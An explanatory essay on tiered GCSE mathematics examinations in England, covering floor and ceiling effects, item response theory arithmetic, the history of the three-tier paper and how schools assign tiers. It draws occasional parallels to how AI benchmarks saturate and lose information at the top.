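# Tiered examinations and tiered AI benchmarks: how floors and ceilings hide what a candidate can do

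## What tiered tests are for, and how a test loses information at its top and bottom

A tiered examination comes in several versions, or tiers, which differ in difficulty and each cover only part of the grade scale. Each candidate sits one tier, and the school usually chooses which one before the examination. Examiners can then ask weaker candidates questions they have some hope of answering, and stronger candidates questions that will stretch them. But a candidate in the lower tier cannot get the top grades, however good their answers are. Some AI benchmarks also arrange tasks in levels, from easy to very hard, and they can lose information in some of the same ways.

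Most of the evidence on tiers comes from the General Certificate of Secondary Education (GCSE), which was introduced in 1986 and which nearly all pupils in England take at about 16. By 2012, candidates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were earning about six million certificates a year in almost 50 subjects, according to the *GCSE Reform Consultation* (2013) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Colleges and employers read the grades as a sign that a pupil is ready for further study or work, and the government uses them to hold schools to account.

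The old grades ran from A* through A to G, with U, for "unclassified", below them. Across all subjects in summer 2012, 7% of results were A*, 15% A, 22% B, 25% C, 16% D, 8% E, 4% F, 2% G and 1% U. Grades D to G were formally passes, but few people outside the examination system treated them as such. *Entry for tiers in Science and Mathematics GCSEs* (Wilson and Gill, 2014) describes grade C as the minimum for a "good pass" and as an important threshold in the measures by which the government judged schools. The old foundation paper in mathematics offered only grades D to G, all below that threshold. In 2017 a scale from 9 down to 1 began to replace the letters, as Ofqual's *GCSE mathematics* (2017) explains, and mathematics kept a higher and a foundation tier. Tiering is now under discussion again. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), the subject-specific part of a consultation on GCSEs from 2029, was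 published on 30 November 2026 and includes a section on it.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in benchmarking, which are selecting the questions, scoring the model's answer to each, and combining the scores into one number. Researchers usually include every question, score each answer 1 or 0, and report the average, called accuracy. Well-known benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMLU, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the maximum that it no longer separates the best ones from each other.

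### The case for tiers

*Low grade boundaries*, an article by Bramley, research director of the examinations group Cambridge Assessment, explains why it would be difficult to set one mathematics paper for every 16-year-old in the country. If the lowest grade required half the marks, all nine grades of the present scale would have to fit into the other half. On a 100-mark paper that leaves five or six marks for each grade, so a couple of slips could lower a candidate's grade, and the strongest candidates would find the paper very easy. If the examiners instead put the lowest boundary near the bottom of the mark scale, the weakest candidates would spend most of the examination failing to answer questions, and their grade would reflect what they did not know.

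Separate papers ease both problems. Each covers fewer grades, so its lowest boundary can be set at a higher share of the marks, and its boundaries can be further apart. Ofqual's *Technical Paper on Tiering* (2013) describes the aim as an examination that candidates find "both challenging and suitable", with the assessment focused on the boundaries appropriate for the candidate. A pupil on the border between E and D gains nothing from questions that separate A from A*.

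Tiering also makes better use of limited examination time. A question that a candidate was almost certain to get right or wrong takes up minutes but adds little to what the examiner knows. Oates (2013), in *Tiering in GCSE*, a discussion paper for Cambridge Assessment, calls the improvement in measurement "a genuine advantage". He counts lower stress as a further benefit, though one that schools could partly achieve by teaching candidates how to handle an examination with very hard questions.

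That advantage depends on the subject. In mathematics, questions differ in difficulty. Adding two fractions is easier than solving a pair of simultaneous equations, and a candidate who can do only the first will earn few marks on the second. Ofqual calls this discrimination by task. A history examiner can ask everybody the same question about the causes of a war and distinguish candidates by their answers. If one candidate lists three causes and another weighs them against each other, the mark scheme places their answers at different levels. This is discrimination by outcome, and it works without tiers because the weakest candidates can start answering a broad question while the strongest still have room to show what they can do.

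The case for tiers also depends on what pupils have studied. Ofqual argued in the 2013 consultation that history teachers can cover essentially the same content with everyone over 14, even if pupils understand it to different depths. In mathematics, Ofqual could point to content that belonged only in the higher tier. It proposed to keep tiers only in subjects where no manageable single examination could both let the weakest candidates show what they knew and stretch the ablest, and where some content could be identified as exclusive to the higher tier. Mathematics and the sciences met both conditions, but English language, English literature and geography, which all had tiers at the time, did not.

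The distinction is less clear than it sounds. Ofqual concedes in a footnote to the technical paper that some subject experts doubt whether examiners can aim questions at a level of difficulty in this way, especially when the levels are supposed to match particular grades. An examiner may write a question for grade C candidates and find after the summer exam that it was too easy or too hard for them. The distinction still applies to AI benchmarks. A benchmark that scores every answer as right or wrong discriminates by task, like a mathematics paper, so its makers have to worry about how hard its questions are.

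### Floors, and two kinds of ceiling

Ofqual's technical paper defines two ways a tier can misreport a candidate. In the floor effect, a candidate who does badly on the higher tier gets no grade but might have got one on the lower tier. In the ceiling effect, a candidate gets the highest grade available on the lower tier but might have got a better one on the higher tier. Both definitions concern candidates in the wrong tier.

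The terms "ceiling effect" and "floor effect" also apply to tests without tiers. A test has a ceiling effect when candidates of different ability get the same top result because the test or its grade scale stops too low, and a floor effect when they get the same bottom result because the test or its scale starts too high.

A ceiling can come from a test's questions or from its grade scale. A question ceiling occurs when the questions are too easy to separate strong candidates, who all get nearly everything right. Re-marking can't show who is better, because the answers don't contain the difference. A grade ceiling occurs when the questions do separate the candidates, and their marks differ widely, but the tier is capped at a set grade. The examiners can then see a difference that doesn't appear on the certificate. Removing a question ceiling takes harder questions and a new sitting, whereas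 the marks behind a grade ceiling already exist, and someone could in principle publish them.

In Ofqual's example, a foundation candidate cannot get more than the tier's top grade. This is primarily a grade ceiling, though there can also be a question ceiling above it, where the paper has no questions hard enough to separate the strongest candidates. A benchmark that reports plain accuracy has no grades, so its ceiling is normally a question ceiling.

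### How much a question reveals

How fast a test loses its grip on candidates above or below its questions is something one can calculate. The tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that place candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. ("Item" is the trade's word for a question.) Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, a guide without formulas from the American testing organisation ETS, describes it as a theory of probability: it gives the chance that a particular candidate will answer a particular question correctly. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, in which that chance depends on only one property of the question, its difficulty:

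p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of a right answer, p, depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty, measured in logits. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one logit higher, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. When ability is lower than difficulty, the same percentages give the chance of a wrong answer, so a candidate three logits below the question has a 5% chance of getting it right. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7.

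It follows that the information in one question, meaning how much the answer adds to an estimate of the candidate's ability, is p(1 − p), where p is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 50% and falls below 0.05 when p is 95%. When a candidate who was 95% likely to answer correctly does so, the examiner learns almost nothing, because a candidate of much higher or slightly lower ability would very probably have done the same. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the ability estimate, is one divided by the square root of the total.

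Classical test theory, an older approach, attaches one standard error to all the scores in a population, while in item response theory the standard error differs from score to score. *Test and item information functions in dexter* (Dexterities, 2018), a tutorial for a piece of testing software, takes this contrast from the psychologist Susan Embretson. It matters for ceilings and floors because the same test can be a good instrument for one candidate and nearly useless for another.

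Take a test of 40 questions, all of difficulty 0, and send in candidates of rising ability.

| Ability | Chance of a right answer to each question | Expected score out of 40 | Standard error of the ability estimate | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 | 0.32 | practically nil |
| 1 | 73% | 29.2 | 0.36 | practically nil |
| 2 | 88% | 35.2 | 0.49 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 95% | 38.1 | 0.74 | 14% |
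| 4 | 98% | 39.3 | 1.19 | 48% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39.7 | 1.94 | 76% |

For the candidate at 0, each of the 40 questions contributes 0.25, for a total of 10, so the standard error is one over the square root of 10, or 0.32. For the candidate at 5, the total is 0.27 and the standard error is six times as large. The expected score also rises by 15 marks between abilities 0 and 2 but by fewer than two between abilities 3 and 5, where one careless mistake can cancel most of the difference. The same thing happens at the bottom of the test, where a candidate at −3 has a 14% chance of scoring zero and a candidate at −5 has a 76% chance.

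A test loses precision gradually as candidates near its ceiling. At ability 2, the test still works tolerably and hardly anyone gets full marks, but the standard error has already grown by half. A top score below 100% therefore doesn't prove that the test is still measuring well.

Examiners can make up for easy questions only by asking many more of them. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Information Function and Misfit Sensitivity*, a chapter of their handbook on measurement, tabulate how many questions it takes to equal ten that are exactly at the candidate's level. It takes 22 when ability and difficulty are two logits apart, 55 at three logits, and 142 at four.

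By the same arithmetic, tiers give more precise results for the same number of questions. Suppose there are two groups of candidates, one at ability 0 and one at ability 3. If each group answers 40 questions set at its own level, the standard error is 0.32 for both. If everybody takes a common paper with 20 questions at difficulty 0 and 20 at difficulty 3, the standard error rises to 0.41 for both groups and is about the same for a candidate halfway between them. The common paper would need 68 questions to bring it back down to 0.32. Ofqual described this choice in 2013 when it rejected a single paper for mathematics and the sciences: either examination time would have to increase considerably, or the regulator would have to accept lower reliability.

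The loss may be smaller in practice. Oates, who called the gain in measurement genuine, also reports that the most recent scrutiny of entries and results suggested untiered papers could measure pupils just as reliably as tiered ones. He gives no figures, so this is hard to weigh. But real tiers should gain less than the invented ones above, because a real paper contains questions of many difficulties and the two tiers overlap.

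Bramley (2014), in *Evaluating the adjacent levels model for differentiated assessment*, simulated candidates on questions from a real mathematics GCSE of June 2012, in which each tier carried 200 marks. He found that two 160-mark tests, built from the easiest and the hardest questions available, would not have given more information at the grade boundaries than the actual tiers did. Test length had the largest effect. He thought better-targeted questions could make up for fewer marks only if examiners placed them precisely at the boundaries, which probably requires a large stock of questions whose difficulty is known from earlier trials. GCSE examiners do not usually have one. Tiers therefore do improve precision, but by less than the textbook case suggests, and the 40-question example is best read as an upper estimate.

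The model also works for AI systems. Hofmann and colleagues use a version that gives each question a second property, its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a right answer climbs with ability. Information then becomes p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the discrimination. They estimated these properties from the results of 102 language models, then simulated a language model whose ability on HellaSwag rose steadily from −7 to +7 during training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very hard by the end, so a fixed set of questions that suited the model early in training would have been a poor choice later.

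The main assumption behind all of this is that a single number, ability, is all that matters about a candidate. Livingston admits that many real tests violate this assumption. A history test with questions on government, technology and the arts does not measure one thing, though it may come close enough for the model to be useful. The one-parameter model also leaves out guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a candidate who knows nothing will get about a quarter of the answers right, so the floor is near 25% and a score of 27% may mean very little. A three-parameter model allows for guessing but needs more data.

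### Why full marks have no finite estimate

The standard error of 1.94 for the candidate at ability 5 understates how poorly the test measures that candidate, because three times out of four they will get all 40 questions right and the test will give no estimate of their ability.

Statisticians commonly estimate ability by finding the value that makes the observed answers most probable. On a test of 40 questions of difficulty 0, the estimate for a score of r is the natural logarithm of r/(40 − r), so 20 right answers give 0, 38 give 2.94 and 39 give 3.66. Above 20, each extra mark moves the estimate further than the one before. Going from 20 to 21 moves it by 0.10, and going from 38 to 39 moves it by 0.72. A score of 40 has no finite estimate, because the formula divides by zero.

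A perfect score has no finite ability estimate because a higher ability always makes that score more probable. The probability of 40 right answers is p⁴⁰, which is 14% at ability 3, 76% at ability 5 and 96% at ability 7, and it keeps rising towards 100% without reaching a peak. A score of zero pushes the estimate down without limit, since the lower the ability, the more probable it is that every answer is wrong. Winsteps' *Extreme scores*, a manual page for a program that fits these models, states that such scores correspond to infinite or indefinite measures, and that the program sets these candidates aside while it estimates everyone else.

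School reports and league tables cannot print an infinite ability estimate, so testers use conventions for perfect scores. Wright (1998) describes eight in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*. One is to subtract half a mark from the perfect score. In the paper's example, 39.5 out of 40 gives an ability of 4.37, while subtracting only a quarter of a mark gives 5.07. Another is to add one right and one wrong imaginary answer to every candidate's record, so that no record is perfect. As a rule of thumb, Wright would place a perfect score at least one logit above the next score down, and would want convincing reasons for going beyond 1.2.

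He acknowledges that the extra knowledge in all the conventions comes from a belief that nobody would have given the candidate this test unless it was roughly suitable, and that a perfect score therefore means an ability only slightly beyond the test's range. That belief is reasonable for a pupil whose teacher chose the paper with care. It is much less reasonable for a candidate who sat an easy paper for some other reason, or for an AI model far stronger than the models researchers wrote the benchmark for. In those cases the reported number mostly reflects the convention. Livingston makes the point more plainly: full marks show that ability is high but not how high, and finding out requires a harder test.

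### When the grades stop before the questions do

A grade ceiling loses information that the test collected. Suppose the top grade on a foundation paper is D, which requires 70% of the marks. If one candidate scores 75% and another scores 95%, both certificates show a D.

The difference between the two candidates is unlikely to be luck on the day. On the 40-question test, 75% is 30 right answers and an estimated ability of 1.10, and 95% is 38 right answers and an estimate of 2.94. The gap of 1.85 is more than twice its standard error of about 0.81. The certificate doesn't show this gap, because both candidates get the same grade. A candidate who scored 69% on the same paper would get a different grade, despite being only six points below the lower of the two, because the grade boundary falls between them.

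Bramley's figures for June 2012 show how much of a real mark scale a single top grade can cover. By then the highest grade on the foundation tier in mathematics was C. The boundary for a C was 110 marks out of 200, or 55%, and 36% of the 19,048 foundation candidates reached it. Grades D to G each covered 21 marks, but C covered every mark from 110 to 200, a range more than four times as wide, so some 6,900 candidates received the same grade. In the simulation, where Bramley assigned every candidate a true ability, the examination gave the right grade to only 59% of those whose true grade was B. Many of them got a C because the foundation tier could not award a B. When he placed the abler half of the candidates in the higher tier and the rest in the foundation tier, the figure rose to 80%.

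Ofqual considered publishing marks in 2013 and decided against it. A mark of 140 represents a greater achievement in a year when the paper is harder, and a mark looks more precise than examiners can vouch for. Grades hide some of the noise in the marking by grouping candidates together. Ofqual accepted that reporting only grades may discard information useful to teachers and pupils, and that students of very different ability can look the same if grades are too wide. The top grade of a lower tier is an extreme case of a wide grade because it has no upper boundary.

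High marks on a foundation paper also do not translate directly into the grade the candidate "should" have had, and Bramley warns against reading his results that way. His analysis assumed that a C stood for the same ability on both tiers, but other research had found that a C could be easier to get on the lower tier. Putting results from different tiers on one scale, known as linking, is a problem in its own right. His sample was also unusual in having about twice as many foundation candidates as higher candidates. In this syllabus, the higher tier covered extra, more demanding content. A foundation candidate with 190 marks out of 200 had shown a firm command of the foundation material but had answered no questions on the extra content.

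## The three-tier mathematics GCSE and the grade its foundation paper could not award

Before the GCSE, 16-year-olds in England could take mathematics at one of two levels. The Ordinary level (O level) was for the most able 20% or so of pupils and the Certificate of Secondary Education (CSE) was for a further 40%, according to Wiffen's *The Algebra Gap Between GCSE and A Level*. In practice, about 80% of school leavers in 1987 had attempted one or the other, according to official figures in Bradberry's doctoral thesis, *Gender differences in mathematics performance* (1991).

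The CSE, the easier examination, had five grades, and officials counted the highest, grade 1, as equal to an O-level A, B or C. CSE pupils could therefore reach the standard of an O-level pass. In 1987 between 4% and 5% of school leavers had a CSE grade 1 as their best result in mathematics, about one in seven of all those who reached that standard. Schools could also enter a borderline pupil for both the CSE and the O-level, as Williams notes in *Tiers before belltime*, an article from the mid-1990s. Under the GCSE a pupil sat only one tier, and the easiest tier had no grade equivalent to a CSE grade 1.

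### Cockcroft's three sets of papers

A government committee on mathematics teaching made the case for different papers within a single system. Its report, Cockcroft (1982), held as principles that an examination should let candidates show what they know rather than what they do not know, and that it should not undermine their confidence. The committee concluded that no single set of mathematics papers could do this for everybody. Teachers would have to advise each pupil on which papers to take, and the committee said that those who hoped to avoid this duty could not.

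It proposed three sets of papers and seven grades, which became A to G. The hardest papers were for pupils expected to get an A, B or C, and the middle papers were for those expected to get a C, D or E, with a B possible. The easiest papers were for pupils expected to get an E, F or G. A candidate at grade F would get about two-thirds of the marks on them, and one who did exceptionally well could get a D, so the ceiling at D is older than the GCSE.

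A ceiling of D on the easiest papers probably looked generous in 1982. The Cockcroft committee equated F with the CSE grade meant for a 16-year-old of average ability, so D was two grades above the average. But in the first GCSE mathematics examination, in 1988, 36.6% of candidates got A to C and another 15.9% got a D, on Bradberry's figures. The median candidate therefore got a D, the highest grade available on Cockcroft's easiest papers.

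Sir Keith Joseph, the education secretary, announced the GCSE to the House of Commons on 20 June 1984 and at first misstated the rule on ceilings (Hansard, 1984, the official record of Parliament). Clement Freud, a Liberal MP, asked whether a pupil who chose questions in the D to G range and excelled could still earn a distinction. Joseph's answer suggested that the higher grades would remain open to such a pupil. Later in the same session he apologised and said that a candidate who took the less demanding papers could not get a higher grade by doing excellently, because teacher and candidate had given up that chance by their "more timid choice".

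A written answer of 5 July, also in Hansard (1984), explained that mathematics needed separate papers because the subject is sequential and only the abler candidates could cover the whole syllabus in the required depth. Joseph made separate papers compulsory in mathematics, physics, chemistry, science and French. In other subjects the examining groups could propose a single paper with questions of varying difficulty.

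### What each tier could award

Each examination board at first chose its own number of tiers in mathematics. Williams reports that boards used two to four tiers, most often three, so there was no single national set of grade ranges in 1988. Wikipedia's *General Certificate of Secondary Education* gives the first ranges as A to C, C to E and E to G, but cites no source. Cockcroft proposed those ranges, but they conflict with a report in the Times Educational Supplement (TES), a weekly paper for teachers. *Board hits back over maths GCSE* says that candidates on the intermediate paper in 1989 could get any grade from C to G.

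The grade ranges are better documented from 1995, the baseline year for *Five year review of standards* (2001) by the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), then the exam regulator. The QCA's second review, *Review of standards in mathematics* (2006), confirms that the 1999 ranges still applied in 2004.

| | Higher | Intermediate | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft's proposal, 1982 | A–C | C–E, with B possible | E–G, with D possible |
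| 1995 | A*–D | B–F | D–G |
| 1999 to 2004 | A*–C | B–E | D–G |

The intermediate tier therefore gained its grade B between 1989 and 1995, most likely in 1994. TES's *Exam body stung into maths rethink* (2002) dates the three-tier structure to that year, when the boards also first examined the 1991 version of the national curriculum.

Even in 1995, the boards arranged their papers differently. One offered six papers in overlapping pairs, which made five tiers, and the Northern Irish board used four papers in pairs, much as Cockcroft had suggested. That year's rules also let boards award some exceptional grades above a tier's usual range, which on the foundation tier would have meant a C. The QCA found that boards generally didn't do this in mathematics, and by 1999 the provision had gone. By then a typical foundation candidate sat two 90-minute papers, each worth 100 marks, and coursework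 counted for 20% of the result.

### How grade C became the pass

No minister declared grade C the pass mark. When the MP Nick Gibb asked in 2003 what marks candidates had needed to pass GCSE mathematics, the schools minister, David Miliband, replied that the GCSE "is not a pass/fail examination" (Hansard, 2003).

Yet the government had set grades A to C apart from the lower grades from the beginning. Joseph promised in 1984 that they would be at least as demanding as the same grades at O level. He gave the O-level boards sole charge of those three grades and had the certificates show them distinctively. Employers and parents already knew what an O-level pass was, and they could see from the new certificate which grades had replaced it.

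People soon spoke of grades A to C as the passes. In January 1991 Edwina Currie, a Conservative MP, asked how many pupils had achieved "an A, B or C pass". The reply, in Hansard's *English and Mathematics*, was that 34% of the eligible year group had done so in mathematics in 1988–89, against 45% in English. For a while newspapers reported passes both this way and across all grades from A to G. The Independent's coverage of the 1994 results gave an overall pass rate for A to G and the share of entries at A to C, which had risen from 42.5% to 53.1% since 1988.

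Official targets used only the second count, which left out grades D to G. In mathematics, 52.9% of the 15-year-olds who attempted the subject in 1988–89 got those grades, while 39.9% got A to C (Hansard, 1990). By 1995 the government wanted 85% of 19-year-olds to hold five or more GCSEs at A to C, or a vocational equivalent, by 2000, according to *Results in spotlight* (1995), a page from the television news service Teletext.

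In February 2000 Porkess sent the education department a discussion paper, *The framework for GCSE Mathematics*, in which he wrote that grade C in mathematics defined a national "pass" in practice. Four years later the statistician Adrian Smith, who led a government inquiry into mathematics education after the age of 14, observed in *Making Mathematics Count* (Smith, 2004) that the public had come, "rightly or wrongly", to regard a C as the minimum acceptable level. He thought that school league tables had much to do with it. Many jobs required a C, but Smith heard that employers were often unhappy with the mathematics of recruits who had one.

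### A grade out of reach

Smith objected most strongly to the foundation tier. By 2004 about half of all mathematics candidates were getting a C or better, but schools were entering some 30% of the age group for a tier on which a C was unattainable "whatever the level of achievement". Smith called this "totally unacceptable". The QCA counted about 747,000 GCSE mathematics candidates in 2004, so the cap applied to roughly 200,000 of them.

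By then, mathematics was the only GCSE subject with three tiers. Smith reports this as a complaint from people who wrote to the inquiry, but other evidence supports it. In *Moving to two-tier GCSE mathematics examinations*, Stobart, Bibby and Goldstein (2005) say that all the other tiered subjects had two tiers, the lower of which covered grades C to G.

The evidence for this first fault, a cap on what the examination could report, is strong because the cap was a published rule. The harm it did is harder to establish. Smith gives no estimate of how many foundation candidates deserved a C, and their papers could not have supplied one. TES reported in 2001 that examiners had to divide the marks on a paper equally among the grades it covered, and that a candidate needed roughly two-thirds of the marks within their reach to get a grade. If the foundation papers followed the same pattern, a quarter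 of the marks were for questions at each of the grades G, F, E and D, with none for questions at grade C, and a D took about two-thirds of the total.

The foundation tier therefore had a ceiling on grades and, just above it, a ceiling on the difficulty of its questions. Even very high marks could not show whether a candidate could do the work expected at grade C. Letting boards award a C on the existing papers would have removed the grade ceiling but not the question ceiling. Later results do not show whether these candidates could have done grade C work either. Bramley's foundation candidates of 2012 could get a C, but by then their tier had questions at that level and included many pupils who would once have sat the intermediate papers.

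Porkess saw a dilemma in any arrangement of tiers. If two tiers offer the same grade, people will come to see one route to it as easier. If they do not, and the boundary falls at the grade that matters, pupils entered for the lower tier are "failures" before they start. The three-tier examination had both problems, because the higher and intermediate tiers shared grades B and C while the foundation tier offered neither. Porkess blamed the subject more than the examiners. He reckoned that mathematics papers at 16 had to cover about five years of "mathematical age", and argued that making mathematics follow the same pattern as other subjects would only replace old faults with new ones. One of his remedies was a middle paper that would be the only route to a C.

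The regulator had a more mundane reason for keeping three tiers. After the curriculum was revised in 1999, schools taught only two mathematics courses to pupils aged 14 to 16, foundation and higher, but for some years they still prepared pupils for three tiers of examination. Smith believed that officials had originally planned to match the courses with two tiers, but had shelved the plan because so much change at once would have been too disruptive.

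### Two routes to a grade B

The second problem in Porkess's dilemma showed most clearly at grade B. The Smith inquiry reported that it had "been informed" that nearly 30% of candidates entered the higher tier until the intermediate tier began to offer a B, and that the share then fell to about 15% and stayed there. The inquiry gives no year or table for these figures, but they are still among the few available on how schools responded to a change in the tiers.

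Published results make the fall plausible. In 1994–95, according to Hansard (1997), 9% of 15-year-olds in England got an A* or A in mathematics and 13% got a B. Only the higher tier could award an A* or A. If about 15% of candidates sat that tier and 9% got an A* or A, at most 6% could have got a B there. The other 7% must have got their Bs on the intermediate tier. These percentages are rounded and their bases differ a little, but at least about half of that year's Bs seem to have come from the intermediate tier.

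The grade had also become more common since 1988, when Bradberry's figure was 8.7% of candidates. The Independent's *Results slide in GCSE exams* mentions an official inquiry into a big increase in B grades in mathematics and science at two boards, which would fit the change to the intermediate tier. But that change cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of pupils with the very top grades rose from 6% to 9% over the same period, and no change to the intermediate papers could have caused that.

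Schools had a reason to move pupils down to the intermediate tier. Pupils who might get a B had previously had to sit the higher papers, but after the change only those who might get an A needed to. Smith had heard that schools and pupils believed a B was easier to get on the intermediate tier, and worried that this gave them a "perverse" incentive to put pupils on an unsuitable course. Smith did not test the belief, but it was enough to reduce higher-tier entries whether or not it was correct.

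A B on the intermediate papers rested on different evidence from a B on the higher papers. On the intermediate papers, where B was the top grade, a B candidate could in principle attempt everything and needed about two-thirds of the marks. On the higher papers, the same candidate could attempt the questions at grades C and B, which made up half of the total, and by the same rule needed about a third of the marks. Actual boundaries for grade C show the same pattern. In 2001, a C took 45% on the intermediate papers of the exam board OCR and 18% on its higher papers. The 18% followed largely from the rule that three-quarters of the higher paper had to be too hard for a C candidate, though critics at the time read it as a sign of falling standards.

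### What pupils were not taught

In mathematics the tiers had different content, so choosing which papers a pupil would sit also meant choosing what they would be taught. A grade cap alone need not affect what pupils learn, because a school could teach them all the whole syllabus and then enter some for papers that tested only part of it.

The QCA's reviewers compared the syllabuses, question papers and mark schemes of 1999 and 2004, and judged that the amount of algebraic manipulation rose steeply from tier to tier. The step from intermediate to higher was larger than the step from foundation to intermediate, and had grown since 1999. They concluded that the higher tier gave pupils a good basis for A level, the examination taken at 18, and that the intermediate tier did not. These are expert judgements, but anybody could check the documents they were based on. Respondents also told Smith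 that pupils with an intermediate B had too little fluency in algebra, and too little practice in reasoning about geometry, to go on to A level without a bridging course.

Stobart and colleagues report that the people who decided who could take A-level mathematics often insisted on a B from the higher tier. The certificate showed one grade, and those who relied on it had begun to ask which papers the pupil had taken. Doug French of the Mathematical Association, a teachers' body, raised the same concern about grade C in 2002. He told TES that pupils could get a C on the intermediate tier after studying significantly less algebra than the higher tier required.

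All of this shows that the courses differed, but not that the tiers held back pupils who could have learned more. In Cockcroft's view the causation ran the other way, because pupils differ widely in what they can learn by 16, teachers ought to teach them different things, and the papers should follow the teaching. Stobart and colleagues describe how teaching and tiering could reinforce each other. A school predicts a C from a pupil's test results at 14. It does not expect that pupil to master the topics associated with grades A and B, such as vectors and the harder trigonometry, so it does not teach them. The pupil then gets a C, and the prediction looks sound. The evaluators put this forward as a possibility and did not measure how often it happened.

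The argument is weakest for the foundation tier, where the cap on grades was tightest. The QCA's reviewers and Smith's respondents were mainly concerned with pupils who might go on to A level, and few foundation candidates would have. The limited evidence about foundation pupils comes from people who knew schools well. John Dunford, president of the Secondary Heads Association, told Williams that higher sets would cover more ground, which left a late developer little chance of switching tier and catching up. His description of how a school timetable works is credible, but it doesn't show how many pupils were affected.

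### Whether the cap cost pupils their motive to work

Smith's best-known complaint about the foundation tier concerns pupils' motivation. Respondents told the inquiry that many pupils felt their teachers had classed them as "failures" before the course began. Smith shared the concern, which others had voiced for years. Patrick Eavis, a head teacher in Hexham, told Williams in the 1990s that tiering in mathematics was the only thing that provoked antagonism in the classroom. (Williams writes that these pupils could get at most a C, but that had been the limit of the old intermediate tier; foundation pupils could get no higher than a D.) In 2006, shortly before the three-tier system ended, TES's *An A for D-grade pupils?* again reported teachers' view that pupils who could get no higher than a D had little incentive to work hard.

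This evidence is all testimony, and nearly all of it comes from adults describing how pupils felt. Smith, Porkess and the TES articles do not compare the effort or progress of foundation pupils with that of similar pupils who could get a C. Such a comparison would have been difficult because schools chose the foundation tier for pupils who were already doing badly, some of whom had lost interest in mathematics long before then.

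Defenders of tiers also argued that they would motivate pupils. Cockcroft feared that papers full of impossible questions would destroy pupils' confidence. Joseph told the Commons that pupils would work harder once they could see that the standard for a grade was within their reach, provided that employers and others recognised the grade's value. A D on the foundation tier was within reach of many pupils, but schools and employers did not treat it as a success and league tables did not count it as one, so the tier met only one of Joseph's two conditions. If he was right about what makes pupils work, the respondents' account is believable, though it does not show how much learning was lost.

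Smith recommended moving to two tiers with overlapping papers as soon as practicable, provided that a pilot already under way succeeded. In June 2004 the government said it would decide that autumn (Hansard, 2004). The decision took longer, and the QCA settled on a foundation tier running from C to G only after a trial of a second design in 2005. Pupils began courses for it in September 2006 and sat the first papers in summer 2008, according to Paton's *Maths with fewer tiers*.

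## Deciding who sits which tier

Once mathematics had two tiers, every candidate could in principle get a C, but someone still had to choose which papers each pupil would sit. No law gives pupils that choice. A reader asked about it under Ofqual's *GCSE maths* (2017), a blog post for schools, and an official checked with the Department for Education and replied that the school decides. The department expects schools to consult the pupil, and a pupil who disagrees can use the school's complaints procedure.

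### From teaching set to entry form

Schools formally enter candidates in February for the summer examinations. In 2017, exam boards usually accepted a change of tier without charge until about 21 April. Some schools made changes up to the day of the examination, mostly for pupils who had unexpectedly missed lessons.

Most of these decisions, however, are made years before February. Wilson and Gill surveyed 171 mathematics teachers and 178 science teachers. They found that schools often sort pupils into ability sets early in secondary school and that very few pupils change tier during the course. The link between set and tier was stronger in mathematics than in science because the two mathematics tiers differ more in content.

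In 2016 Ofqual interviewed 21 staff at 12 schools about how they chose a tier for each pupil. The schools first put pupils into sets between the ages of 11 and 14, using national tests taken at 11, reasoning tests and their own tests. The set determined which syllabus a pupil studied. Teachers then tracked each pupil's progress with past papers, whose grade boundaries they knew, and many schools held a full mock examination in the autumn before the real one. The class teacher usually made the final decision, often with the head of department. At one school sets 1 to 4 took the higher tier and set 5 took foundation, unless a teacher asked for an exception.

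Pupils in the middle sets were harder to place. Many schools taught them the higher content first and moved some of them down later, since a pupil moving up would have had to learn the extra content in the time left. So a school can correct an early placement that was too high more easily than one that was too low. The early judgement also limits what anyone later learns about the pupil. Something similar happens when developers give an AI model harder tests for dangerous capabilities only if it does well on easier ones.

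### What a wrong entry costs

In the current mathematics GCSE, the foundation tier covers grades 5 to 1 and the higher tier covers grades 9 to 4. The higher tier also has a "safety net" grade 3 for candidates who just miss a 4. This grade typically covers about half as many marks as a normal grade, according to Ofqual's *GCSE tiering decisions for summer 2019* (2019). Candidates who fall below it get a U. The table shows what happens to candidates of the same standard on each tier.

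| Standard of the candidate's work | Foundation result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Grade 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grade 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper half of grade 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower half of grade 3 | 3 | U |
| Grade 2 | 2 | U |

Candidates at grades 4 and 5 get the same result on either tier. The foundation tier has a ceiling above that range, and the higher tier has a floor below it. According to a reader's comment on Ofqual's 2017 post, one board's higher tier that summer required 18% of the marks for a 4 and 12% for a 3, so a candidate just over six percentage points short of a 4 got no grade. A 4 on the foundation tier required 50%.

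Schools find out about a wrong entry only when the tier was too high. If a pupil gets a U, the head of department can see on results day that the pupil probably sat the wrong papers. A pupil who could have got a 7 but sat the foundation tier gets a 5, which looks like a success, and the certificate does not show the tier.

Ofqual advises schools to enter pupils for foundation if their target is a 4 or a 5. These pupils can get their target grade on either tier, and on foundation a bad day would lower their result by a grade or two rather than leave them without the qualification. But a pupil with a target of 5 who would have done better than expected cannot get above a 5 on foundation. Ofqual acknowledged that some organisations recommended the higher tier for the same pupils.

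### How well teachers can predict

Tier entry depends on a forecast of each pupil's result. In *Can teachers enter candidates appropriately for examinations involving differentiated papers?*, Good and Cresswell (1988) concluded from experiments that, by the January before the examination, teachers could predict results accurately enough to enter almost all their pupils at the right level.

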